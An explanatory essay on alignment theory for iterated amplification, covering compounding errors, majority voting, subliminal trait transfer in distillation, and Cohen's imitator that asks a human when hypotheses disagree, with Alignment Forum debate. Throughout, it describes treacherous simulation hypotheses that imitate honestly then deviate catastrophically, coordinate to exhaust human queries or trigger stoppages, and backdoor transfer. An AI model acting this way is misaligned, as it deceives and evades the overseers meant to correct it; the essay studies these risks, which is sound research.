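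A commenter under *Prize for probable problems* stated an equivalent condition in 2018, that the series of log(1 − p(i)) must converge. The commenter imagined each model answering the questions it was confident about and passing the rest to its predecessor, with the hardest reaching the human. A model that passes on too many questions wastes the human's time, but a single overconfident answer anywhere in the chain can cause a safety failure. The commenter also doubted that a model could learn to recognise unfamiliar questions, because later rounds will produce kinds of question that nobody can sample yet.

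Christiano replied that this isn't quite how amplification works, because the system breaks hard problems into simpler pieces until they resemble questions from training, instead of handing them to a weaker but more reliable agent. An earlier model also generally takes no more compute to run than a later one. On this account, p(i) mostly measures how often the system makes a mistake in splitting a problem, answering the pieces or recombining the answers.

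Christiano agreed, though, that the questions change as amplification proceeds, and that developers need a guarantee about questions they can't yet draw examples of. He also narrowed the definition of failure, accepting a wrong guess about what the user wants if the model treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible because of it. This could make each p(i) much smaller, but the sum still has to stay small. He was optimistic that a model could learn to avoid irreversible mistakes entirely, but admitted that this might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

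### Voting among samples

One source of p(i) is errors in the human's calls to the current model. Suppose the human makes ten calls to answer a question, each call independently goes wrong with probability e, and a single wrong call spoils the answer. The chance of a spoiled answer is then 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰, or about 10e when e is small. If distillation copies the amplified system faithfully, the next model has an error rate of about 10e and the one after that about 100e. Even an initial error rate of one in a million grows to about 63% after six rounds.

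Christiano proposed a remedy in 2016 that he called reliability amplification. In its simplest form, the developers run the whole ten-call process three times and take the majority answer. If a single run is wrong with probability q, the vote is wrong only when at least two runs are, which has a probability of 3q² − 2q³. With q at about 10e, the new error rate is

3 × (10e)² = 300e².

If e is below about 1/300, this is smaller than e, and the errors shrink faster with each round. Otherwise, they grow despite the vote.

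| Round | No vote, starting at 0.1% | Vote of three, starting at 0.1% | Vote of three, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.003% | 13% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.00002% | 86% |

The vote triples the compute needed for each training answer, but the distilled model still needs only one call per answer, so the increase doesn't multiply from round to round. The threshold depends heavily on the number of calls used to produce an answer. With 100 calls instead of ten, e has to be below about one in 30,000.

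The arithmetic holds only if two sound runs give the same answer. They would for a sum, but two sound transit plans may share hardly any words. Christiano therefore has three agents talk for a while and propose one answer each. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two of the three agents are bad, the procedure can't be expected to work, but that happens only about 3e² of the time. The usual difficulty is a single bad agent, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good answer they didn't think of. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the good agents can't tell which answers are good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

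Long tasks are harder still because, if the three agents vote on each action separately, choosing one agent's first move may commit them to a plan that only that agent understands. If that agent fails later, the others can't take over. They would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The agents also need to be about equally able. The probability that at least one of the three is bad is about 3e, so if a bad agent can out-argue two good ones, the group may be less reliable than a single agent. Arguing also leaves them less time to work on the question.

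Reliability amplification makes the system more reliable but somewhat less capable, while ordinary amplification does the reverse. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would make the system both more capable and more reliable overall. He considered this quite plausible but not certain, and thought that cascading failures could otherwise be fatal.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

An imitator with an error rate of 0.1 per cent might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any given question wrong, or it might always be wrong about the same one question in a thousand. A vote among three runs removes nearly all errors of the first kind but none of the second, since all three runs make the same mistake. If the runs put the same subquestions to the same model, errors of the second kind grow as they would without a vote, from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent in three rounds. Developers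 could make the runs' errors somewhat more independent by having each run split the problem differently, so that a question the model always gets wrong might come up in only one of them.

Captured predictions are mistakes of the second kind. In the transit example, the captured imitator recommended the station route with probability about 0.92. A majority of three samples recommends it about 98 per cent of the time, and a larger vote is almost certain to. Letting the samples discuss the question wouldn't help much either, because the simulators also choose what each sample says in support of the others.

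Majority voting works against simulation hypotheses that have little weight. If they hold 1 per cent of the weight and all predict the same false answer, while the rest of the weight is on the human's answer, a vote of three reduces the chance of the false answer from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Once the false answer has a probability above one half, voting makes it more likely, so reliability amplification is a defence only when the honest hypothesis already has most of the weight.

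### Errors over long sequences

Researchers in imitation learning studied a related kind of compounding error long before iterated amplification. One wrong step can lead an imitator into situations the expert never met, where it may make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. An imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, and because the first mistake is about equally likely at any step, an average of half the steps remain when it happens.

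The follow-up paper *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If every item should repeat the last one, one slip makes all later items wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of one in a thousand when the previous item is correct, 100 steps would produce 0.1 wrong items on average if each slip affected only one item. The average rises to about 4.7 when the learner predicts from its own outputs.

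Ross and his co-authors proposed an algorithm called DAgger to prevent this. The learner acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. The extra loss is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If she can usually recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

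For years this seemed to show that imitation from recordings alone was inherently worse over long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the difference came from how researchers scored the learner. If it maximises the probability of the entire record, as language models do in training, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected loss against the expert is at most

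8R × ln(2N/δ) ÷ n.

n is the number of complete demonstrations, N is the number of candidate imitators the learner chooses among, and R is the most that a whole run can gain or lose. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With about a million candidates, R set to 1 and δ to 0.01, about 15,000 demonstrations bring the bound to 1 per cent, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss didn't increase with the length of the task.

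The proof avoids compounding errors by considering each run as a whole. The loss is at most R times the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at least once in the run, and that chance falls in proportion to 1/n. The bound depends on the logarithm of N, much as the mistake bound depends on the logarithm of the honest hypothesis's starting weight.

The conditions are hard to meet in HCH. Each demonstration must cover the entire task, but nobody can record the real human in every seat of a large tree. The formula also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. For an expert who sometimes varies, as people do, the loss falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n in the worst case. The bound also scales with R, so if one wrong answer could do a million times more harm, the developers would need a million times as many demonstrations for the same protection.

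Another condition is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examines the case where none does. Ordinary next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next small piece of text, can then do worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. The paper presents a more robust version whose factor grows roughly in proportion to the length, and proves that no training objective of this kind can do better. Other methods can avoid the growth in principle, but they require more computation.

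Iterated amplification also has a noisy teacher, because the amplified system includes its helpers' mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that observes an expert with random errors at a rate of η per step and is meant to match the expert without the errors. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), where H is the number of steps. With 1 per cent noise, this factor is about 2.8 for a 100-step task and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step task. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert about situations the learner itself has reached, the requirement grows only with H², so going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 100.

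Sriraman and colleagues also tested their version of learning from queries on sums of 31 numbers, with a fifth of the expert's steps corrupted, and on school mathematics problems. It clearly beat learning from recordings when the noise was high, and did about as well when the noise was low. But their noise is random. An expert whose errors come from a simulation hypothesis would give the same false answer whenever the learner asked about the same situation, so repeated queries would only reinforce the error.

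Errors compound faster when actions vary continuously, as in steering a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this with tasks that have discrete actions, where errors compound less. Written answers are discrete, so the results for discrete actions are the better guide to HCH.

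### What happened in the 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's experiment with iterated amplification was an early test of whether errors would grow out of control when a model learns from answers it helped produce. Four processes ran at the same time. In the first, the hand-written stand-in for the human answered questions with the model's help, and the system recorded every decision. The second trained the human predictor on those records. This training had to continue because the model's subanswers changed as the model improved. The third used the predictor and the model together to answer more questions, and the fourth trained the model on those answers.

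One of the five tasks was to work out where a given number ends up after applying a rule that rearranges 64 numbers up to 64 times. Repeatedly halving the number of applications gives six levels, from 64 applications down to one, and a wrong answer at any level would spoil those above it. The other tasks included tracing an item in a forest of linked points back to its root, and evaluating a variable defined in terms of a long series of earlier ones.

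The model learned all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question because the system also had to generate the training answers. Training stayed stable even though no one told the model whether its answers were right.

Christiano and colleagues compare their method to dynamic programming, in which a computer solves a large problem using stored solutions to smaller ones. The comparison helps explain the stability. The stand-in's rules for splitting questions and combining answers were exact, and the easiest questions needed no help, so there was always a base of correct answers. The system also kept recomputing its training answers with the latest model, so an early mistake disappeared once the model got the smaller questions right. The formula for p(i) assumes that a spoiled round stays spoiled,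 but in this experiment the damage was repairable.

That is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but errors in how a person splits questions would return each time the system recomputed an answer. The experiment also relied on a set of training questions that already covered the subquestions. In realistic use, the designers would have to build such a set themselves, and the model's errors might be worst where the set had gaps.

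Later work has mostly used parts of the procedure rather than all of it. Alignment researchers have noted a parallel with training a language model on its own conclusions. The model first reasons at length, which resembles amplification, and then learns to give the conclusion directly, which resembles distillation. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines the outputs of several weak models piece by piece as they write and trains a stronger model on the result. The stronger model improved on both familiar and new kinds of data, which supports the claim that a group of weak supervisors can teach better than one. But the student was a stronger model to begin with, so its improvement doesn't measure how errors grow when each student becomes the next helper.

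### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also copy properties of a teacher that nobody sees in its answers. Cloud and colleagues showed this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In a typical experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any reference to the trait and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure with 10,000 samples per student and measures the trait with 50 open-ended questions, such as what the student's favourite animal is.

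Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a starting model, but not when they started from different random weights. In theory, they explain, if both start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions training the student on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

Later experiments show that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students, mostly small Pythia models, on number sequences. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured the increase among those students.

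| Teacher and student (Pythia unless stated) | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

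All of these results are statistically significant, but the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had declined.

The advantage of a shared start largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a small piece of text) instead of from finished text. Students with different starting weights or training data then acquired the preference too, with no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. In tests with larger models and other families, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This matters for iterated amplification because developers distilling one model into another would often use the probabilities, which contain more information than the text.

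Researchers still disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different things. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that student and teacher must share internal structures that link a bias to a pattern in the output, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues discarded the order of the numbers and kept only how often each occurred, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of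 the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

The student may not acquire exactly the traits the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that broad training questions can help a trait transfer between different models.

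Reading the training answers isn't enough to establish what a distillation step in iterated amplification passes on. Developers could remove every suspicious answer and still transmit a bias, especially if they start each new model from the same weights as the last. Starting from different weights should weaken the transfer through text, but it offers less protection if they train on probabilities. The experiments by Tang and colleagues cover one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would fade or grow over ten steps. They also concern mild preferences for animals, trees and colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions earlier work on the transfer of backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger and are closer to what a patient simulator would do.

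None of this is evidence that simulation hypotheses arise in real models. The experimenters put the trait into the teacher themselves, and it showed up as soon as they asked about it, whereas a patient simulator would avoid revealing it so soon.

The finding about divergence tokens also suggests that capture might leave no trace in the data used to train the next model. If simulators give exactly the human's probabilities on every training question, a captured teacher and an honest one produce the same data. Training a new model on this data involves the same hypotheses as before, with the same starting odds, so the new model may be captured for the same reason without inheriting anything from its teacher. Models from different rounds could then fail from a common cause, and a vote among them could be unanimous for a wrong answer.

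## Can asking the real human often keep the predictor honest?

Frequent queries can keep the predictor honest if the predictor asks the human whenever credible hypotheses disagree and the honest hypothesis is always among them. In principle this would stop even patient simulators, but it could take a very large number of queries.

Ordinary checks miss patient simulators because the developers don't know which question the simulators are waiting for. The developers don't need to know this if the predictor asks the real human whenever its hypotheses disagree. When a simulation hypothesis predicts a false answer, it disagrees with the honest hypothesis, which triggers a query. The developers then use the human's real answer, and the simulation hypothesis loses its weight.

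### Learners that admit ignorance

The standard model of such a learner is KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). The learner faces a series of questions, which an adversary may choose. It must either answer each one to within ε of the truth or say that it doesn't know, in which case somebody tells it the answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. Both the chance of failure and the number of times the learner says it doesn't know must stay below chosen limits.

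One of their examples is a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs. The owner predicts when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, and otherwise waits to see what happens. Each night of waiting rules out at least one pair, so he waits at most 89 nights. In general, a learner choosing among K hypotheses that make definite predictions needs at most K − 1 queries.

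A real person may answer the same question differently each time, which makes learning slower. To estimate how often the human would choose the harbour route, to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, the learner needs about 26,500 answers to that one question. Taylor estimates that with K hypotheses about a variable human, the learner needs roughly K/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues prove a limit of the same form.

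KWIK learning can take far more queries than learning by guessing takes mistakes. Suppose the human approves a plan only if it meets every condition on a hidden list, drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that can guess "no" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) queries, because it has to ask even when "no" is very likely, and each "no" rules out very few of the possible lists.

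### Taking the lowest probability

Christiano's rule for trees of clones takes the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. The rule is safe only when the hypotheses nearly agree. In the transit example, the lowest probabilities are 0.01 for the harbour route and 0.3 for the station route. Rescaling turns them into 0.03 and 0.97, so the imitator would almost always recommend the station route, as the simulators want.

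Cohen and colleagues use the same lowest probabilities but don't rescale them. Their imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the human.

| | Harbour route | Station route | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Simulation hypothesis | 0.01 | 0.99 | |
| What the imitator does | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Final recommendation, including her answers | 0.49 | 0.51 | |

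The simulators have still raised the chance of the station route from 0.30 to 0.51, but their gain is limited. If θ is the chance of asking the human, no answer can become more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the human alone (1.69 times here), as long as the honest hypothesis is credible. An answer she would never give keeps a probability of zero, however much weight the simulators have.

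### Which hypotheses count as credible

The imitator ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. A hypothesis is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The developers choose α, and a smaller value admits more hypotheses, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it query the human more often.

At most 1/α hypotheses can be credible at once. When simulation is ahead by a million to one, α must therefore be below about one in a million, or the honest hypothesis may not be on the list of credible hypotheses. If the honest hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops off the list is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. If the developers start counting after the early questions, when w is about one in a million, an α of 10⁻⁹ limits the chance of losing the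 honest hypothesis to about 0.1 per cent.

### How quickly the queries become rare

The main theorem limits the chance of asking, summed over the imitator's entire life. If θ(t) is the chance at step t and A is the number of possible answers, then

expected sum of θ(t)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³.

Because the right-hand side is finite, the chance of asking has to shrink over time, but the queries never have to stop. For example, a chance of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a limit of this kind. It would produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and two million in the first trillion, so the total would keep growing while the share of steps with a query fell.

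In the travel-agent example, Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which involved a client. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their preferred mix of restaurants. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the travel agent an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. After 1,000 steps of one run, the credible hypotheses gave one type of restaurant probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, while the correct probability was 0.22.

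The theorem's limit is much higher than this result. For the travel agent, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the real sum can't have been more than the expected number of queries. For the transit example with two possible answers, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴. If α has to shrink along with w, the limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness. They suggest reducing the limit by starting with a run of consecutive queries, so that the human's answers raise the honest hypothesis's weight before the imitator acts alone. They don't know whether a better proof could give a smaller limit.

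### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The factor of 1 + θ also limits the harm over a whole run, because the factors for successive steps multiply. If the chance of asking is 1 per cent at each of 100 steps, no sequence of events can become more than 1.01¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7) times as likely as it would be with the human in charge. A disaster that would have a one-in-a-million chance with the human in charge would then have a chance of at most about 2.7 in a million.

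The general theorem is weaker, since the limit on asking holds only on average. A rare disaster might happen only in runs where the imitator stays uncertain for unusually long. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a bound that falls to zero as the event becomes less likely under the human, but only very slowly. If S is the limit on the sum of θ³ and t is the number of steps, the bound is below 1 only when the event's probability under the human is less than

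e^(−c), where c is the cube root of t² × S.

For the 32,768 steps of the travel-agent example, c is about 6 × 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the probability of a disaster unless its probability under the human has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. It shows that the method works in the limit, but doesn't provide a usable safety margin, except for events that the human would never cause. The imitator won't cause those either, as long as the honest hypothesis stays credible.

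### What the guarantee assumes

Cohen announced the result on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). He presented it as a way to limit what a model with its own goals could achieve inside a predictor. Many of the post's 123 comments were about the assumptions.

The first assumption is that one of the hypotheses matches the human exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, and hope that a close approximation is enough. Li and colleagues left open the case where no hypothesis is correct for KWIK learning in general. Arbital's entry *Reliable prediction* adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

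The developers also have to choose α well, which means estimating the honest hypothesis's starting weight. In the comments, Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, described what could happen if α is too high. His example has 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, and all but the honest one contain planners that behave well until the human is distracted and then kill her. With an α of 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 hypotheses are credible, and the honest one is very unlikely to be among them. The credible hypotheses all predict the fatal action, so the imitator doesn't ask the human. Later queries get no response, and the imitator eventually learns that doing nothing is the correct imitation of her. With an α below 10⁻¹⁰, the honest hypothesis is credible too, so the imitator asks in time. Holtman accepted that the method works in that case.

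The bound on unlikely events also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the human and the environment must react the same way whether the imitator or the human chose an action. Kosoy pointed out that these are physically different events and that an attacker might exploit the difference. She also noted that the method controls only the imitator's outputs, so a malign hypothesis might instead affect the world through physical side effects of running the computation. The best protection she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

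### A million queries

In the running example, simulation outweighs the honest hypothesis by a factor of 2²⁰ once the early questions have eliminated the poor predictors. If one simulation hypothesis has all of that weight, a single query on the question where it deviates removes it. But there are 2²⁰ ways to add 20 bits to a program that is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, and each resulting program weighs as much as the honest hypothesis. If the extra bits determine which question the program answers falsely, there are 1,048,576 rivals that each deviate on a different question. Each deviation triggers a query that eliminates one rival, so a learner that must never err asks 1,048,576 times.

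The learner can't just follow the majority, even though nearly all these queries seem wasted. In those queries, one hypothesis disagrees with up to a million others and the majority is right. Christiano explains the problem in his first comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. On one of the questions, every hypothesis except the honest one might give the same catastrophic answer, and the learner can't tell that question from the rest. Cohen remarked that the questions aren't quite alike, because the learner will have eliminated some hypotheses along the way, but he agreed with the conclusion.

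Kosoy sketched an algorithm with nearly the same cost, for yes-or-no questions and a human who always gives the same answer. Let s be an upper limit on the total weight of the simulation hypotheses and h a lower limit on the weight of the honest one. The learner gives an answer if no remaining hypothesis disagrees, or if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than s, since the simulators can't have tipped the balance. Otherwise it asks. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to s, each query removes at least one hypothesis, so the total is about

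log₂(1/s) + s/h.

If s is 2⁻⁸⁰ and h is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that means 80 queries to learn about the human and about a million to eliminate the simulators. Kosoy assumed that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe, and that asking the human instead of answering is always safe. She said the second assumption can and should be questioned.

A million queries is expensive but possible. Ten people each answering one question a minute would need about a year of working days. The mistake bound for the same rivals is only 20, so developers who can tolerate a few errors could avoid most of the work. If the human's answers vary, Taylor's formula gives about 10¹⁰ queries at an accuracy of 0.01. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with the square of s/h when simulators make small changes to the probabilities. If s/h is 2²⁰, its square is about a trillion.

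An HCH tree needs still more precision. Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the chance of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's, and thought the number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. In a tree of N calls, ε may have to be as small as 1/N. Cohen also doubted that a larger ε would be enough. He thought his method could meet such a target but hadn't proved it, and his closest result also depended on the honest hypothesis's starting weight. He was 75 per cent confident that this was a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

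### Could the ratio be 2¹⁰⁰?

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settled the number of queries for a human who always gives the same answer, but he listed three remaining problems. The first was the size of s/h, which he thought had a significant probability of being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At a billion queries a second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. He reasoned that if a complete model of the human takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest model to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion.

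Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out the true answer and also determine when to deviate from it, so the part that does the first job should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can produce a longer one and then run it. Cohen accepted that if his argument were right, developers could just use the simplest model and wouldn't need the queries. He said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

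Kosoy first argued that a very high ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a simulation ourselves, and that we would then have bigger problems than AI risk. After Christiano objected, she withdrew this argument and conceded that a simulation hypothesis can save many bits on the bridge rule. She then proposed a prior in two parts. The first penalises long descriptions of physics. The second draws the bridge rule from large random machines that are easy to run, so a long bridge rule is penalised only slightly. Simulators would then gain almost nothing by shortening it.

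Christiano had considered something similar and found that a giant universe could run every possible computation, leaving the bridge rule to pick out the one an attacker wanted. Kosoy answered that a random machine is very unlikely to contain the particular rule needed. Christiano worried more broadly that any remaining flaw in a hand-written prior gives attackers an opening. Kosoy thought most flaws would favour attackers from universes that share the flaw, who would target universes like their own and leave ours alone. Neither could calculate the ratio, and the number of queries depends directly on it.

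### Would the simulators spread out their false answers?

The count of a million also depends on each rival deviating on a different question. Cohen thought this unlikely, because some decisions matter much more than others and many simulators would choose the same ones. A single query could then eliminate thousands of rivals. If the simulators spread out instead, they would exhaust the developers' willingness to ask, but each would benefit from that whether or not it took part, so none has much reason to choose a less important question to help the others.

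Christiano replied that a simulator has no reason to deviate on a question where discovery is almost certain if there is another where it is unlikely. If the developers will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent simulators, he argued, the developers should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. Cohen answered that no opportunity is unguarded, because the imitator asks the human whenever a credible hypothesis deviates. Both arguments seem sound. Cohen's holds as long as the developers keep answering, while Christiano's applies once they refuse or raise α to reduce queries. Cohen himself described a simulator whose best remaining hope is that others deviate first and the operators then quietly raise α.

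Hubinger suggested that simulators might cooperate by copying the human perfectly until the honest hypothesis drops off the list, and then deviate together. Cohen replied that perfect copying doesn't reduce the honest hypothesis's weight, so with a low enough α it never drops off. Another commenter, Ofer, thought simulators might sacrifice themselves for one another if they would rather have any one of them take control than have the experiment shut down. Cohen expected few simulators to have this preference, since a world run by a random rival would probably be worth little to them.

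### The cost of running many hypotheses

The second problem Christiano raised was computing power. He expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, but this method must consult every credible hypothesis before each answer. He estimated that each answer would take s/h times as much computation, which would be a million times as much even at the optimistic ratio.

Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms probably consider several plausible hypotheses, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm that considers both itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano pointed out that the malign hypothesis needs to consider only a short list, while the developers' learner needs a list broad enough to include the honest hypothesis. Kosoy hoped to show that if a learner finds one hypothesis, it also finds any others that hypothesis has found, but she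 didn't know how to prove it.

Hubinger first objected that the method assumes a perfect Bayesian learner and so avoids the real problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a perfect Bayesian can also select a model containing hostile agents, and that this method prevents some of the harm. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still doubted that it would apply to neural networks, because ordinary training finds one network that performs well rather than every hypothesis that fits the data.

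Developers could train several networks from different random starting points and ask the human whenever the networks disagree, as Kosoy suggested. Vlad Mikulik and Hubinger both warned that such networks may make the same mistakes. If the networks all give the same false answer, the human won't be asked. Mikulik still considered an ensemble safer than a single model. Cohen agreed that the errors might be correlated, and claimed only a theoretical solution, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

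In iterated amplification, errors can also grow from round to round, as the commenter adamShimi pointed out. Kosoy replied that more rounds are like a longer period of imitation, so the developers could compensate with a more cautious setting. But after enough rounds, the amplified system would be too complex for any hypothesis to match exactly, and she hoped her infra-Bayesian theory could handle this. Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds could be chained but would "definitely grow".

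### If every system stops to ask

The third problem was that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. If AI systems run much of an economy, a new kind of event could make each system's hypotheses disagree at once. The people on call couldn't answer trillions of queries, and waiting for them might be dangerous, since a power grid or an aircraft can't pause. This is a serious objection to treating "ask the human" as a safe default. Simulators who can't get a false answer past the check might even find it useful to cause such a stoppage.

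Kosoy's answer was to avoid depending on so many systems. The developers would begin with one AI project to research how the world should organise itself, and would rely on its solution instead of their own. A single research project can wait for a reply, so the stoppage is manageable at the start, but the later problem is left to a plan that doesn't yet exist.

### Later results

Later work reduces the number of queries by assuming more about the questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can query a mentor a limited number of times. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, calculated as the product of its chances in each round. It can apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an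 algorithm for settings where some errors ruin the whole attempt. Given a similar assumption, called local generalization, the algorithm's query rate falls towards zero.

That assumption rules out much of the behavior that makes simulation hypotheses hard to eliminate. A simulator can copy the human on a thousand questions about construction costs and deviate on the next, even if that question differs from the others only in a date. An agent that could safely assume similar questions have similar answers could dismiss such a hypothesis. But a small difference in wording can rightly change a person's answer, so the developers would need a measure of similarity that reflects how the human thinks.

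## Do shorter predictions and smaller distillation steps reduce the risk?

Shorter predictions greatly reduce one risk, because they keep the imagined human out of a future that may contain hostile AI. Smaller distillation steps lower the total risk only if the risk of each step shrinks faster than the step does. Developers can use either without the other. They could predict a person's answers ten minutes at a time and still distil a huge tree of those answers in one step, or they could predict a year of someone's thought with a model only slightly better than the last.

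### Four ways to get more thought out of an imitator

Kosoy has compared four ways of amplifying an imitator. Suppose the developers want a report that would take a researcher 1,000 days to write.

The most direct way is to predict what she will have written 1,000 days from now. Kosoy considers this the strongest method but also the least safe, because the prediction has to account for everything that happens in the meantime. If hostile AI takes over in the second year, the most accurate prediction of the final report is whatever that AI would put in its place. Developers who act on the report then let an AI from an imagined future influence the present. Kosoy suggests giving the imagined researcher a button to report an attack, but a surprise takeover would leave her no chance to press it.

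The developers could instead predict one day of work, give the resulting notes to the researcher at the start of the same day, and repeat this 1,000 times. Kosoy calls this a "groundhog day" scenario. The researcher knows about the earlier sessions only from the notes, but the imagined world never gets more than a day older. This method is weaker because she spends part of each session catching up and may have intuitions that she can't put into words.

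Another option is to let the researcher mark her work as a success or a failure and skew the predictions towards success. Nothing passes from one attempt to the next, so the imitator only needs to predict well from one starting situation, which may take less training data. Kosoy thinks this is weaker than repeated sessions but about as safe.

Finally, the imitator can predict many copies of the researcher working at the same time, with strict rules about what they pass to each other, as in HCH. This method suits only tasks that people can divide, but Kosoy at first thought it was the safest, because the work takes about an ordinary day and leaves no extra time for hostile AI to appear.

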